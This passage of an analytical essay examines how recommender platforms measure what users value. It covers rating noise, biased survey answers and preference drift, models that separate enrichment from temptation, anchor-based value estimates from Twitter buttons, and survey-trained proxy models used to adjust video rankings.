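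Noise of this kind limits how well any model can predict ratings. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, treat each rating as the user's average rating for that item plus random noise. A perfect model would predict the average but not the noise, so its root mean squared error would equal the noise's standard deviation. Researchers call this floor the *magic barrier*. A model whose error on old data falls below it has probably fitted the noise in those ratings.

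The estimate of the floor comes from 6,299 new opinions that 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave on films they had already rated. If someone gives a film 8 and later 6, the average is 7 and each rating is one point away from it, so the formula gives a variance of 1. With only two ratings, this method underestimates the variance by half on average, because the calculated average always lies exactly between them. The floor is the square root of the variance, so if nobody's taste had changed, the true floor would be about 1.4 times the estimate.

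Noise in the answers can also change which system wins a comparison. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) scored three recommenders against successive rounds of ratings, in which the same users rated the same items, and found that the ranking of the recommenders could change from round to round. A platform that picks a model based on one small set of answers should therefore repeat the comparison with new answers.

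Some answers may not express any wish. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on *non-attitudes*, answers people give out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study of American public opinion, some people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Adding an "I don't know" option markedly changes the distribution of answers. A feed survey could therefore offer "no opinion", and treat a high share of such answers about a category as a sign that the question doesn't suit that category.

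Discarding people who contradict themselves changes whose opinions count. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from data on AI systems, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. The inconsistent raters had therefore been answering differently, on average, from the others. If tired or less educated users contradict themselves more often, removing them reintroduces a form of nonresponse bias.

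### Errors that lean one way

Averaging answers removes random errors but not errors that most people make in the same direction. Repeating the question doesn't expose those errors either. Chen and colleagues found that members' expected ratings differed from their later ones by only 0.02 stars on average, but a member who rates serious films generously to seem cultured could do so both times.

Researchers can use logs to find such errors when the question is about a fact. In 238 cases, MovieLens members said they had not seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, and typically about four years earlier. In 202 others, members rated a film within half an hour of saying they had not seen it, too soon to have watched it. These numbers are small compared with the 26,020 answers, but they include only the errors that showed up in the logs. Researchers can't use logs in this way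 to check answers about whether an evening was well spent.

*Social desirability*, the wish to give an answer that others would approve of, is harder to detect because no log holds the true answer. One remedy is to disguise the embarrassing answer. If that answer is yes, the app tells each user to toss a coin in private, say yes on heads, and answer truthfully on tails. If 65% say yes, then 50 of every 100 did so because of the coin, and 15 of the remaining 50 meant it, so the true share is 30%. Only a no shows what a particular user thinks, because a yes may have come from the coin. But half the answers carry no information, and a personal ranking can't be based on the yeses because there is no way to know which are sincere. The method also doesn't help when a user wants to look good to herself.

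Question order can also affect answers. Suppose 50% of users call a clip worthwhile when that question comes first, but only 40% when it follows a question about regret. If the app randomises the order, the average will be 45%, which matches neither set of answers. Randomising still allows a fair comparison between gossip and science clips if the order affects both equally. To check whether it does, the platform can compare the answers to whichever question each user saw first. The same approach works for the wording effects covered in the discussion of single-item questions.

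People also use rating scales differently. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that ratings in a music app depended more on who was rating than on the song. When the app required people to listen longer before they could give a "like" or "super-like", they gave more dislikes, and a randomised trial confirmed the effect. In the MovieLens study, a member's own average predicted her later rating slightly better (correlation 0.31) than the film's average among all members did (0.25). But most of those films came from the site's top recommendations for that member, so they probably differed less in quality than films in general.

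If users in one country rate most things 4 or 5 and users in another rate most things 3 or 4, a ranking trained on raw scores will favour videos popular in the first country. Subtracting each country's average removes the difference in generosity, but also any real difference in satisfaction. The platform could instead ask people in both countries to rate the same few videos, then use the gap between their ratings to adjust their other scores. This works only if the videos are equally good for both audiences, so a comedy that depends on local jokes would be a poor choice. Ghafouri and colleagues add that groups may understand the question differently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting". Checking whether each person answers consistently would not reveal this, so the platform also has to interview people about what they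 thought the question meant.

Mood adds random error to ratings if bad moods are equally common with every kind of video. But suppose the woman with the short-video app watches gossip when she is exhausted and science on Saturday mornings. Her exhaustion may then be part of the reason she rates gossip low. To look for this effect, a platform can check whether her ratings within one session are more alike than her ratings of similar clips on different days. It can then compare her ratings of gossip and science within the same session. This comparison would be better evidence if the platform chose the session's clips at random, since the clips she picks also depend on her mood.

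Hindsight makes a judgment depend on how things turned out. If an old valve snaps while a viewer is following a video on repairing a tap, she may give the video one star even though its advice was sound. Asking her before the repair would avoid this, but her answer couldn't reflect whether the advice worked. Averaging over many viewers removes most of the effect of luck, because the valve won't snap for all of them. It doesn't help when an outcome affects everyone, as when a concert recommended in a video is later cancelled.

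### A mistake or a changed mind

If a user says in January that she wants more gossip and in March that she wants less, one of her answers may be wrong, or her taste may have changed. Said and Bellogín count changes of taste as noise in their formula, which makes sense when estimating how well a fixed model can predict. A platform that wants to follow her reflective preference has to distinguish changes of taste from mistaken answers.

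The feed itself may have changed the user's preferences. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) builds models from three psychological effects. *Mere exposure* makes people like things more as they become familiar. In one advertising experiment, each additional exposure raised ratings of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when something drew attention to its unfamiliarity. *Operant conditioning* draws people towards content that turned out better than they expected and away from content that turned out worse. *Hedonic adaptation* returns their satisfaction to its usual level over time. In one study, people's reported happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks. In another, happiness with a chosen sticker fell by 4.5 points over three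 days.

In the mere-exposure model, a user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item she sees. Suppose a pure gossip clip scores 1, her taste for gossip starts at 0.2, and the fraction is a tenth. After five such clips, her taste is 0.53. If the app then asks whether she wants more gossip, she may sincerely say yes, even though the feed produced much of that wish. Curmei and colleagues tested their models only in simulations and warn that the models need checking against real data, so the speed of change in this example is illustrative.

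Boredom can instead lower ratings. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) criticises treating the number of plays as a direct measure of liking, because people tire of an item the more often they return to it. A listener who rates a song 5 on Monday and 3 after the twentieth play may rate it 5 again next summer.

A platform can separate errors from real changes of mind by repeating a question after different lengths of time. Suppose two answers disagree 18% of the time when given a couple of days apart, and 30% of the time when given two months apart. If the error rate stays at 10%, about 19% of users have changed their minds over the two months. The short gap should be long enough for people to forget their first answer, or the platform will underestimate the error and overestimate the change.

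Three rounds of numerical ratings are enough to estimate both random error and real change in people's opinions. Suppose ratings from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.72, and those from the first and third at 0.648. If random error were the only cause of differences between rounds, all three correlations would be equal. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.8, which is the *reliability* of the ratings, the share of their variation that reflects real differences. The correlation between people's true opinions in neighbouring rounds is then 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. The calculation assumes that ratings are equally reliable in every round and that opinions drift without systematically returning to where they began. The second assumption fails if people get bored and the boredom later wears off.

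This shows whether opinions changed but not why. The platform could show one random group five gossip clips a day for two weeks and another group one a day, then ask both about the same new gossip clip. A difference would show that exposure had changed their answers. The platform could then give both groups the same feed for a month and ask again. Any difference that remained would reflect a lasting change of taste, because a temporary effect such as boredom would have faded. The experiment can't determine whether the platform should serve the tastes users had before or the ones it helped to create.

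### Answers shaped by the ranking

Most people can only judge what the platform has shown them. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) defines a recommender's target as the rating a user would give a film if she were made to watch it. The method first uses people's viewing to model which films each of them is likely to consider, then uses that model to correct the predicted ratings. A traditional recommender gives little weight to the few dramas watched by someone who mostly watches westerns, even if she loved them. The correction depends on viewing patterns showing why people chose what they did. A friend's recommendation that led her to a single drama would barely show in those patterns.

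A post's position in the feed also affects whether people choose it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of a feed with ten popular posts. They rotated the order between participants, so the same post appeared at different ranks but with mostly the same neighbours. Participants chose up to three posts they wanted to read and then rated six of the ten. Moving a post from the top to anywhere from sixth to tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%, so a post that 30% of people would choose at the top would be chosen by about 20% in those lower places.

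Ratings of the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not differ significantly by position. This is a reason to ask people about posts rather than count their clicks, at least for posts they have already looked at. The test covered only the top ten posts of a feed that Reddit had already filtered for popularity, so the result may not extend to posts much further down. Participants also rarely named rank as a reason for their choices, which suggests that a survey should ask users what they thought of a post rather than why they clicked.

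A visible score can influence answers more directly. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were shown a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. They checked for copying on MovieLens by comparing members' expectations with the site's predictions, rounded to the nearest half star. The two matched 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the researchers paired each expectation with the prediction for another of the same member's films. Copying was therefore rare, if it happened at all. A platform that displays scores or like counts could hide them from a random group and see whether the answers change.

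A platform can learn about items its ranking would never pick by filling a few places in the feed at random from the whole catalogue and asking users about those items. It knows each item's chance of appearing, so it can weight the answers without guessing why the item was shown. But the app with ten million daily users in the earlier example collected only 45,000 answers a day by asking about one video in 1,000. If those videos were all picked at random from a catalogue of ten million, the platform would get fewer than two answers per video a year. It could learn how people generally feel about repair clips, but it would have too few answers to tell whether a particular clip suits a particular user.

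Random placement also leaves users free to skip the video or ignore the question. And it can't undo the effects of past feeds, because someone who has watched gossip for two years brings that experience to a randomly chosen lecture. To correct for those effects, the platform would need a group whose feeds had differed from the start, or at least for many months.

### A checklist for a survey measure

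Anyone who wants to judge a platform's survey measure could ask these questions.

- What share of the people asked gave an answer, and was it the same in each group under comparison?
- Has the platform heard from a random sample of people who had ignored the survey, or does it only have a model of them?
- How often does the same person give the same answer a few days later, and how often after a few months?
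- Do the results hold when the wording or the order of the questions changes?
- Do different groups understand the question in the same way and use the scale alike?
- Do the answers cover items that the ranking would not have shown?
- If the platform corrected the answers, did it test the correction on data that had played no part in building it?

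## Combining ratings with choices to estimate value and temptation

A survey measure could pass all these checks and still partly reflect impulse, because a user who rates a gossip clip straight after watching it may still feel its appeal. Her choices aren't purely impulsive either, since she sometimes picks the video that will do her more good. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) therefore treat ratings and choices as different mixtures of value and temptation, and try to estimate both by combining the two kinds of data.

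In their model, each item has an *enrichment* u, which is what the user gets out of it, and a *temptation* v, which is its immediate appeal to her. She picks the option with the highest *choice score*, and her rating rises with the *feedback score*:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

feedback score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v

The two weights lie between 0 and 1 and can differ between users. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. They don't define enrichment further, so it could stand for long-term benefit or for what the user says she wants. Their model concerns which item a user picks, while Kleinberg and colleagues model how long she stays.

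Suppose the choice weight is 0.25 and the feedback weight is 0.75, and the app has a science video (item A) and a gossip clip (item B).

| | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.725 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.525 |

If the app offers both A and B, the user picks B, although she would rate A higher. A ranking would therefore put B first if trained on her clicks and A first if trained on her ratings.

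### When recommending the better video backfires

Ranking by ratings seems clearly better only when the user has nowhere else to go. Suppose she could switch to another app, with a choice score of 0.5 and an enrichment of 0.1. If the platform recommends A alone, she leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 0.1. If it recommends B, she stays and gets 0.4. Similarly, one of the three researchers returned their first Netflix DVD, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, unwatched after four months. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

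Now suppose her outside option is revising for an exam, with the same choice score but an enrichment of 0.8. Recommending B draws her away from revising and halves her enrichment for the evening. Recommending A does no harm, because she ignores it and goes on revising. In this model a sufficiently tempting suggestion can do unlimited harm, whereas in most theories of recommendation an extra suggestion can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it.

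Anwar and colleagues think the model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where a user takes in a post almost as soon as she sees it and hardly chooses it.

### The locally greedy rule

The platform usually doesn't know what else the user could be doing at a given moment. It can still calculate the enrichment it expects from recommending an item:

expected enrichment = P × u + (1 − P) × w

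P is the probability that she picks the item, and w is the average enrichment of the outside option she takes when she doesn't pick it. Suppose w is 0.1 and the choice scores of her outside options are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Average choice score of outside options | Chance she picks A | Chance she picks B | Expected enrichment from A | Expected enrichment from B |
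|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 97% | 0.46 | 0.39 |

B is the better recommendation when the alternatives are attractive, and A is better when they are less attractive. She gains 0.8 over the outside option each time she picks A and 0.3 each time she picks B, so A is better if she would pick it more than three-eighths as often as B.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform can maximise total enrichment over many rounds by always recommending the available item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round. They call this rule *locally greedy* because it ignores later rounds. Two rounds of the example show why it works, although greedy rules often fail. With the less attractive alternatives in the second row, starting with A gives an expected enrichment of 0.46 in the first round. In the 45% of cases where she watches A, the platform shows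 B next, since nobody in the model watches the same item twice. Otherwise it shows A again. The expected total is 0.89, compared with 0.85 if the platform starts with B and then shows A.

If she watches A the first time it is shown, both plans show her each video once, and the order makes no difference. If she doesn't, the greedy plan shows her A again instead of B. The full proof uses the same kind of swap for plans of any length.

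The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except the user's current outside option, and that watching one video doesn't change what she gets from another. It would fail for a short documentary that left her curious about longer ones, because showing the documentary early would have a value that the rule ignores.

### What two scores cannot reveal

A platform observes neither enrichment nor temptation. Suppose it at least knew both scores exactly, and call the choice score c and the feedback score r. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives r − c = (λ_F − λ_C)(u − v). The second formula alone gives u − r = (1 − λ_F)(u − v). Together they give

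u = r + q(r − c), where q = (1 − λ_F)/(λ_F − λ_C)

Enrichment is therefore the feedback score plus a correction, which is positive for items that users rate more highly than their choices suggest. In the example, q is 0.5, so A's enrichment is 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.9. But the platform can't calculate q without knowing the weights, and other weights fit the same scores equally well.

| Choice weight | Feedback weight | q | Item A | Item B |
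|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | u = 0.900, v = 0.200 | u = 0.400, v = 0.900 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | u = 0.725, v = 0.375 | u = 0.525, v = 0.775 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | u = 1.425, v = −0.325 | u = 0.025, v = 1.275 |

The model is not identifiable from the scores alone, even with more videos, because each new video adds two unknowns along with its two scores.

The ambiguity can change what the platform recommends. Suppose the first row is true but the engineers believe the second, in which ratings contain no temptation. If outside options average 0.4, they will expect 0.38 from A and 0.51 from B, and recommend B. The user then gets 0.39 on average, when A would have given her 0.46. The engineers have mistaken temptation in B for enrichment. Their mistake does not affect the chance that she picks each video, which depends only on the choice score.

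The platform could find q from one item of known enrichment, provided that the user's weights are the same for every item. If it learnt that A was worth 0.9, it could calculate that q is 0.5. But it would need a measure of A's worth that is free of temptation, and even an answer given the next day may be influenced by it. Guilt can also cause a problem. If it makes a user rate gossip below what it is worth to her, q should be negative, which the model does not allow.

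### The estimation algorithm

Anwar and colleagues limit the values that enrichment and temptation can take, rather than fixing the weights in advance. As in the model of return times, u and v come from multiplying a user's vector by an item's, but here both users and items have separate short vectors for enrichment and temptation. The first entry in each of a user's vectors is always 1, so the first entry in each of an item's vectors represents what the item offers everyone. The users' other entries describe individual taste, and Anwar and colleagues assume that these average zero. These restrictions rule out many solutions, since a few numbers per item must account for every user's reactions, but the paper doesn't include a proof that only one solution remains.

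The platform needs a record of the user's ratings, what it recommended in each round, and what she chose, including when she chose to do something else. The algorithm starts from provisional values for all the vectors and weights, then repeatedly adjusts them to minimise a weighted sum of two kinds of error. For each rating, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. For each choice, it is the amount by which any rejected option outscores the chosen one. If the user took B when the current estimates give A 0.6 and B 0.5, the error is 0.1. If B already scores higher, the error is zero.

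The published formula for the second error has the wrong sign, so minimising it would reward wrong predictions. Even with the sign corrected, a model that gave every option the same choice score would have no error on choices, so an engineer would probably have to require the chosen option to score higher than the others by some margin.

The platform also has to estimate the outside options, which it never sees. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of these options follow a normal distribution and estimate its mean and spread from how often users decline the recommendations. They suggest estimating the options' average enrichment through brief surveys about what people do off the platform.

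They also assume that the enrichment and choice scores of outside options are independent, even though the choice score includes enrichment. With a choice weight of 0.25, independence requires each extra point of enrichment to come with a third of a point less temptation on average. If more enriching options tend to have higher choice scores, the ones users choose over a recommendation will be more enriching than average, and the formula will underestimate the benefit of letting the user leave.

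The model in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* separates the two systems without ratings, based on how often people choose each option. However, its proof requires that System 1 pick each option with a probability proportional to its appeal. The analyst must also know how often a person picks each option from every possible pair and trio. A catalogue of 250 videos has 31,125 pairs and about 2.6 million trios, and the platform would have to offer each of them many times.

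### Tests on simulated users

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. The users' choice weights clustered around 0.25 and their feedback weights around 0.75. Each simulation ran for 75 rounds. In the first 25, users saw 15 random items, which gave the algorithm data to learn from. In the remaining 50, they saw 15 items picked by the new method or by ranking on enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. The researchers ran every simulation five times.

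In one scenario, the outside options were less enriching than the platform's items (averaging −5, compared with 10) and more tempting (averaging about 12, compared with 0). Ranking by clicks or temptation gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept them on the platform. In the opposite scenario, where the outside options were more enriching and less tempting, the usual rankings harmed users by keeping them from those options. The new method gave users the most enrichment in both scenarios, whether it used true or estimated values. It still did best when a few items had extreme values.

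As in the simulations of return times, the users' behavior followed the model exactly. The new method was also the only one that took outside options into account, so the results do not show how much of its advantage came from separating enrichment from temptation. A fairer comparison would be with a method that ranks by ratings but shows nothing whenever the outside option is likely to be better.

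The lists of 15 raise another difficulty, because the theorem concerns recommending a single item. The user picks the item with the highest choice score, so the list's value depends only on that item. If A has the highest expected enrichment and B the second highest, but B has the higher choice score, a user shown both will pick B. Filling a list with the items that have the highest expected enrichment is therefore not always optimal.

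### The MovieLens test

For a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues used a MovieLens dataset of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The dataset includes people's ratings but not the films they turned down, so the researchers simulated the missing choices. They took a random sample of users and films, and treated each of 25 ratings per user as a separate occasion on which she chose a film. For each occasion, they used the earlier ratings to generate a list of films that a recommender might have shown her, and assumed she preferred the film she rated to everything on the list. If the film she rated was not in their sample, they counted it as an outside option.

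They also set the feedback weight to 1, which means assuming that the unknown q is zero, because they expect temptation not to affect ratings on a site people visit mainly to rate films. Chen and colleagues describe a MovieLens rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the match between member and film, and noise from the occasion, such as the member's mood or who she watched the film with. The test counts all four as enrichment.

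The simulated choices are even less reliable. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined ratings that 24,812 users entered between 2015 and 2018. About 49% of these users entered all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85% did so within five days. They were mostly recalling films they had seen over many years, prompted by lists on the site. The order of the ratings therefore does not show the order of viewing, and a series of ratings entered in one afternoon is not a series of choices about what to watch. The test may be measuring how easily a film comes to mind, or how often MovieLens lists it, rather than how tempting it is.

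Anwar and colleagues then treated the estimated values as the truth, simulated 50 further rounds of viewing, and found that their method gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks. No real person saw the recommendations, although they regard the result as proof that the method works with real films and real users. The result was also predictable from the theorem, under which the greedy rule is best in a world that follows the model. The test shows that the model can be fitted to a large set of ratings. A field test would record what the platform offered and what users chose, randomly assign users to different rankings, and ask them later about the whole evening, including what they did after closing the app.

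### Calibrating every action with one trusted action

Another way to supply the missing information is to assume how one action relates to value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button to estimate how clicks, replies and retweets relate to value. They assumed that users never press the button on tweets they value. They call such an action an *anchor* because its known relation to value lets them interpret the other actions.

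The anchor must meet three conditions. A user's chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the tweet, whatever else she has done with it. Pressing the button must not affect the other recorded actions, which is plausible because it is usually the last thing she does with the tweet. And a press must be equally strong evidence that she values the tweet whether or not she opened it first.

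Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of notifications about tweets, covering millions of users. They assume that users value half of the notifications an algorithm picks and none of those sent at random. If users click on 16% of random notifications, 16% is therefore the click rate for notifications they don't value. Suppose an algorithm sends 10,000 notifications and users click on 2,000 of them. Users would value 5,000 of these notifications and click on 16% of the other 5,000, which is 800 clicks. The remaining 1,200 clicks would be on notifications they value, so a clicked notification has a 60% chance of being one the user values.

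The next step uses the anchor. Suppose users pressed "See less often" on 60 of the notifications they had clicked. All 60 must be among the 800 they didn't value, so users pressed the button on 7.5% of those. Now suppose they retweeted 400 of the tweets they had clicked on, and pressed the button on 3 of those. At a rate of 7.5%, 3 presses imply 40 tweets they didn't value, so a retweeted tweet has a 90% chance of being one they valued.

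The calculation goes badly wrong if it ignores that people often read a tweet before rejecting it. Suppose there were 40 more presses on notifications that nobody had clicked. Someone who ignored clicks would divide all 100 presses by the 5,000 unvalued notifications and get a rate of 2%. At that rate, the 60 presses after clicks would imply 3,000 unvalued notifications among the 2,000 clicked, and an impossible −50% chance of value.

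Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They compared three versions of a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. In the first, value was the only link between actions. In the second, some actions also required others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. In the third, people were also more likely to press the button after clicking on or opening a notification.

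| Action | Value as the only link | With required steps | With reading before rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

These are the estimated probabilities that a user values a notification after each action, before the researchers replaced negative estimates with zero. Only the third version gives plausible results. It also accounts for how the user opened the notification before a long stay in the app, which a fixed weight for each action would miss. The estimated probability that the user values the notification is 91% if they opened it from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if they clicked it while already in the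 app.

Milli and colleagues judge the method by whether it puts the actions in a sensible order, rather than by engagement, because they want to measure something else. But they added the last link after seeing that the second version made most actions look like bad signs, so the sensible order is partly a result of their revision. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, which would be a more independent check, but do not report doing so.

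The method values spending more than 20 seconds on a tweet above favouriting or retweeting it, which is worrying for anyone who wants to separate considered wishes from impulses. A reader can spend that long on a quarrel, and is unlikely to ask for fewer quarrels while absorbed in it. Because users press the anchor while reading, it can identify content they reject immediately, but the method will count content they regret the next morning as valuable.

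The click estimates have a similar weakness because they depend entirely on the comparison with random notifications. Milli and colleagues warn that if the algorithm was built to attract clicks, its notifications may get more clicks for reasons other than value. The estimates also assume that nobody values a random notification. If users valued 20% of random notifications, the chance that a user values a notification they clicked would rise from 60% to 67% in the example.

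### When the anchor is biased

Facebook's "hide" button is a less safe anchor than it looks. Writing for Facebook, Tas and Wang (2015) explained in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* that hiding a post is usually a strong sign that someone did not want to see it, but that a small group of people hid almost every post, even after liking or commenting on it. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed*, relaying a report in Slate, says these people used the button to clear away posts they had read, as others archive email. The same article says that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, which is over 100 times as much per person as everyone else.

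People like this would distort the estimates for every action they take before pressing the button. Suppose that in the Twitter example, users who clear away what they have read press it on 12 more of the retweeted tweets, all of which they valued. The estimated press rate among clicked notifications that users don't value rises from 7.5% to 9%, and the 15 presses on retweeted tweets now imply that users didn't value 167 of those tweets. The estimated chance that a user values a tweet they retweeted falls from 90% to 58%, although nobody's opinion of any tweet has changed.

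Allowing for a fixed share of mistaken presses would not fix this, because the mistakes are concentrated among tweets that people liked enough to retweet. Facebook dealt with this by giving "hide" less weight for people who used it on nearly everything. An anchor model could exclude those people's presses, but the remaining presses would still come mostly from a small minority of users, whose dislikes would determine the estimated value of everyone's clicks.

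A favourable action is no safer as an anchor. Milli and colleagues considered using favourites but noted that people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. Before relying on any button, a platform could ask a random sample of people who have just pressed it why they did. It should compare the answers of those who had liked, shared or replied to the item with those of people who had not, because a press that means different things in the two groups will bias the estimates for those actions.

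## Using a few survey answers to rank everything

A survey lets the platform choose whom to ask and about which video, instead of relying on whoever happens to press a button, but it gets very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video app Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched ninety videos every evening would answer about once every 111 days, but the ranking system has to score new videos for her every evening.

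Platforms use the few survey answers they have to train a *proxy model*, which predicts the answer for every user and every video. Before training it, they ask about a random sample of views and weight the answers to make up for people who don't respond. Then they decide which predictions are confident enough to act on, adjust the ranking scores and run an A/B test. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published two accounts of this process. Its staff designed the surveys, ran the tests and chose which results to publish, and outsiders don't have the data to check them.

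### Three questions about a video

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions in the video feed of a large, unnamed social media platform. They collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Measure | What users had to say | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return intent | How likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like this one | 63,708 |
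| Interest match | To what extent the video matched their interests | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | Whether the video was worth their time | 76,263 |

Each question had five possible answers. The first measure, which the researchers call "Retentive Relevance", asks users to predict their own behaviour. Eight Americans tested the wording in half-hour interviews, and seven could reliably tell return intent from the other two measures. That is a small test for a question that people in 18 countries then answered, many of them in translation.

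The question appeared right after a video, next to a thumbnail that the user could play again. The system picked videos at random, including ones that users had skipped. This avoided the bias of asking only about watched videos, but it probably put the question about worth at a disadvantage, since users can hardly judge the worth of a video they skipped.

Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers so that respondents matched the wider group of users in age, region, activity and time on the platform. Like any propensity weighting, this does not correct for people who skip the survey because of their opinion of the video.

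### Predicting who comes back the next day

The researchers then tested whether a survey answer helped predict whether the user would return the next day. They counted her as returning if she watched more videos that next day than the least active 5% of active users. Their baseline model included her activity over the past four weeks and on the day of the survey, her reactions to the video, and the video's topic. They added survey answers to this model one at a time.

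The table lists each model's accuracy and its AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who returned than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
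| With return intent | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

The question about return intent improved the predictions, but the other two questions gave no statistically significant gain. The answers were most useful for people the platform knew little about. For these people, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, far more than any like, share or comment did.

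The paper ran the surveys separately but gives one baseline for all three questions, so some of the difference between the questions could come from who answered them. A difference of five percentage points is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

It is also unsurprising that a question about returning predicts returning. A user may say she is likely to come back because the video was good, or because she opens the app every morning whatever it shows her. The baseline includes her past activity, which removes some of the effect of habit. But she also knows things her history doesn't contain, such as whether she has an exam tomorrow or is about to delete the app. This knowledge helps predict her return but provides no information about the video.

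### From a prediction to a ranking score

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to apply the answers to every video. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the platform's existing predictions of what the user will do with the video, her usual rates of engagement, the video's attributes, her past reactions to content, and signs of negative feedback. They trained the model to separate "likely" and "very likely" from "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and left out neutral answers because including them lowered the AUC by 2.3%.

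The ranking then uses the predicted probability p to adjust the score that each video already has:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β(0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, and otherwise 0

The constants α and β control the size of the adjustments, but the paper does not give their values. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A gossip clip has a base score of 0.75, and the proxy model predicts a 20% chance that the user would say she would return for more like it. That prediction is 0.18 below the lower threshold, so the clip's score drops by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, to 0.66. In the table, this moves the clip from first place to last.

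| Video | Base score | Predicted probability | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Repair | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Science | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.75 |

A demotion starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, while a boost is always the full amount. A science clip with a prediction of 0.77 would gain 0.05, and one with 0.75 would gain nothing. Videos between the thresholds keep their scores, so uncertain predictions do not change the ranking.

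Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions above it would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of negative predictions below it would be. They therefore accept that the ranking will demote many videos that users would have come back for, although it demotes a video only slightly when the prediction is just under the threshold.

The missing neutral answers may inflate these figures. Suppose 1,000 surveyed videos have predictions above 0.76, and users answer favourably about 640 of them, unfavourably about 160 and neutrally about 200. Without the neutral answers, 640 of 800 predictions are correct, or 80%. But the live ranking can't leave out the videos that users will feel neutral about, because they can't be identified in advance. Only 64% of the 1,000 videos it boosts would get a favourable answer. The paper does not report how common neutral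 answers were or whether the researchers set the thresholds without them.

A model can also achieve high precision without improving the ranking. Suppose loyal users answer "likely" for every video and everyone else answers "unlikely". A proxy model that identified loyal users would be right every time, but it would add the same 0.05 to every video's score for a loyal user, leaving the order unchanged. To measure how useful a proxy is for ranking, the platform should test whether the proxy correctly predicts which of two videos the same user would rate higher.

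### Fourteen days of results

Bakhshi and colleagues tested the new ranking against the old one for 14 days and report these changes.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
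| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| All negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |

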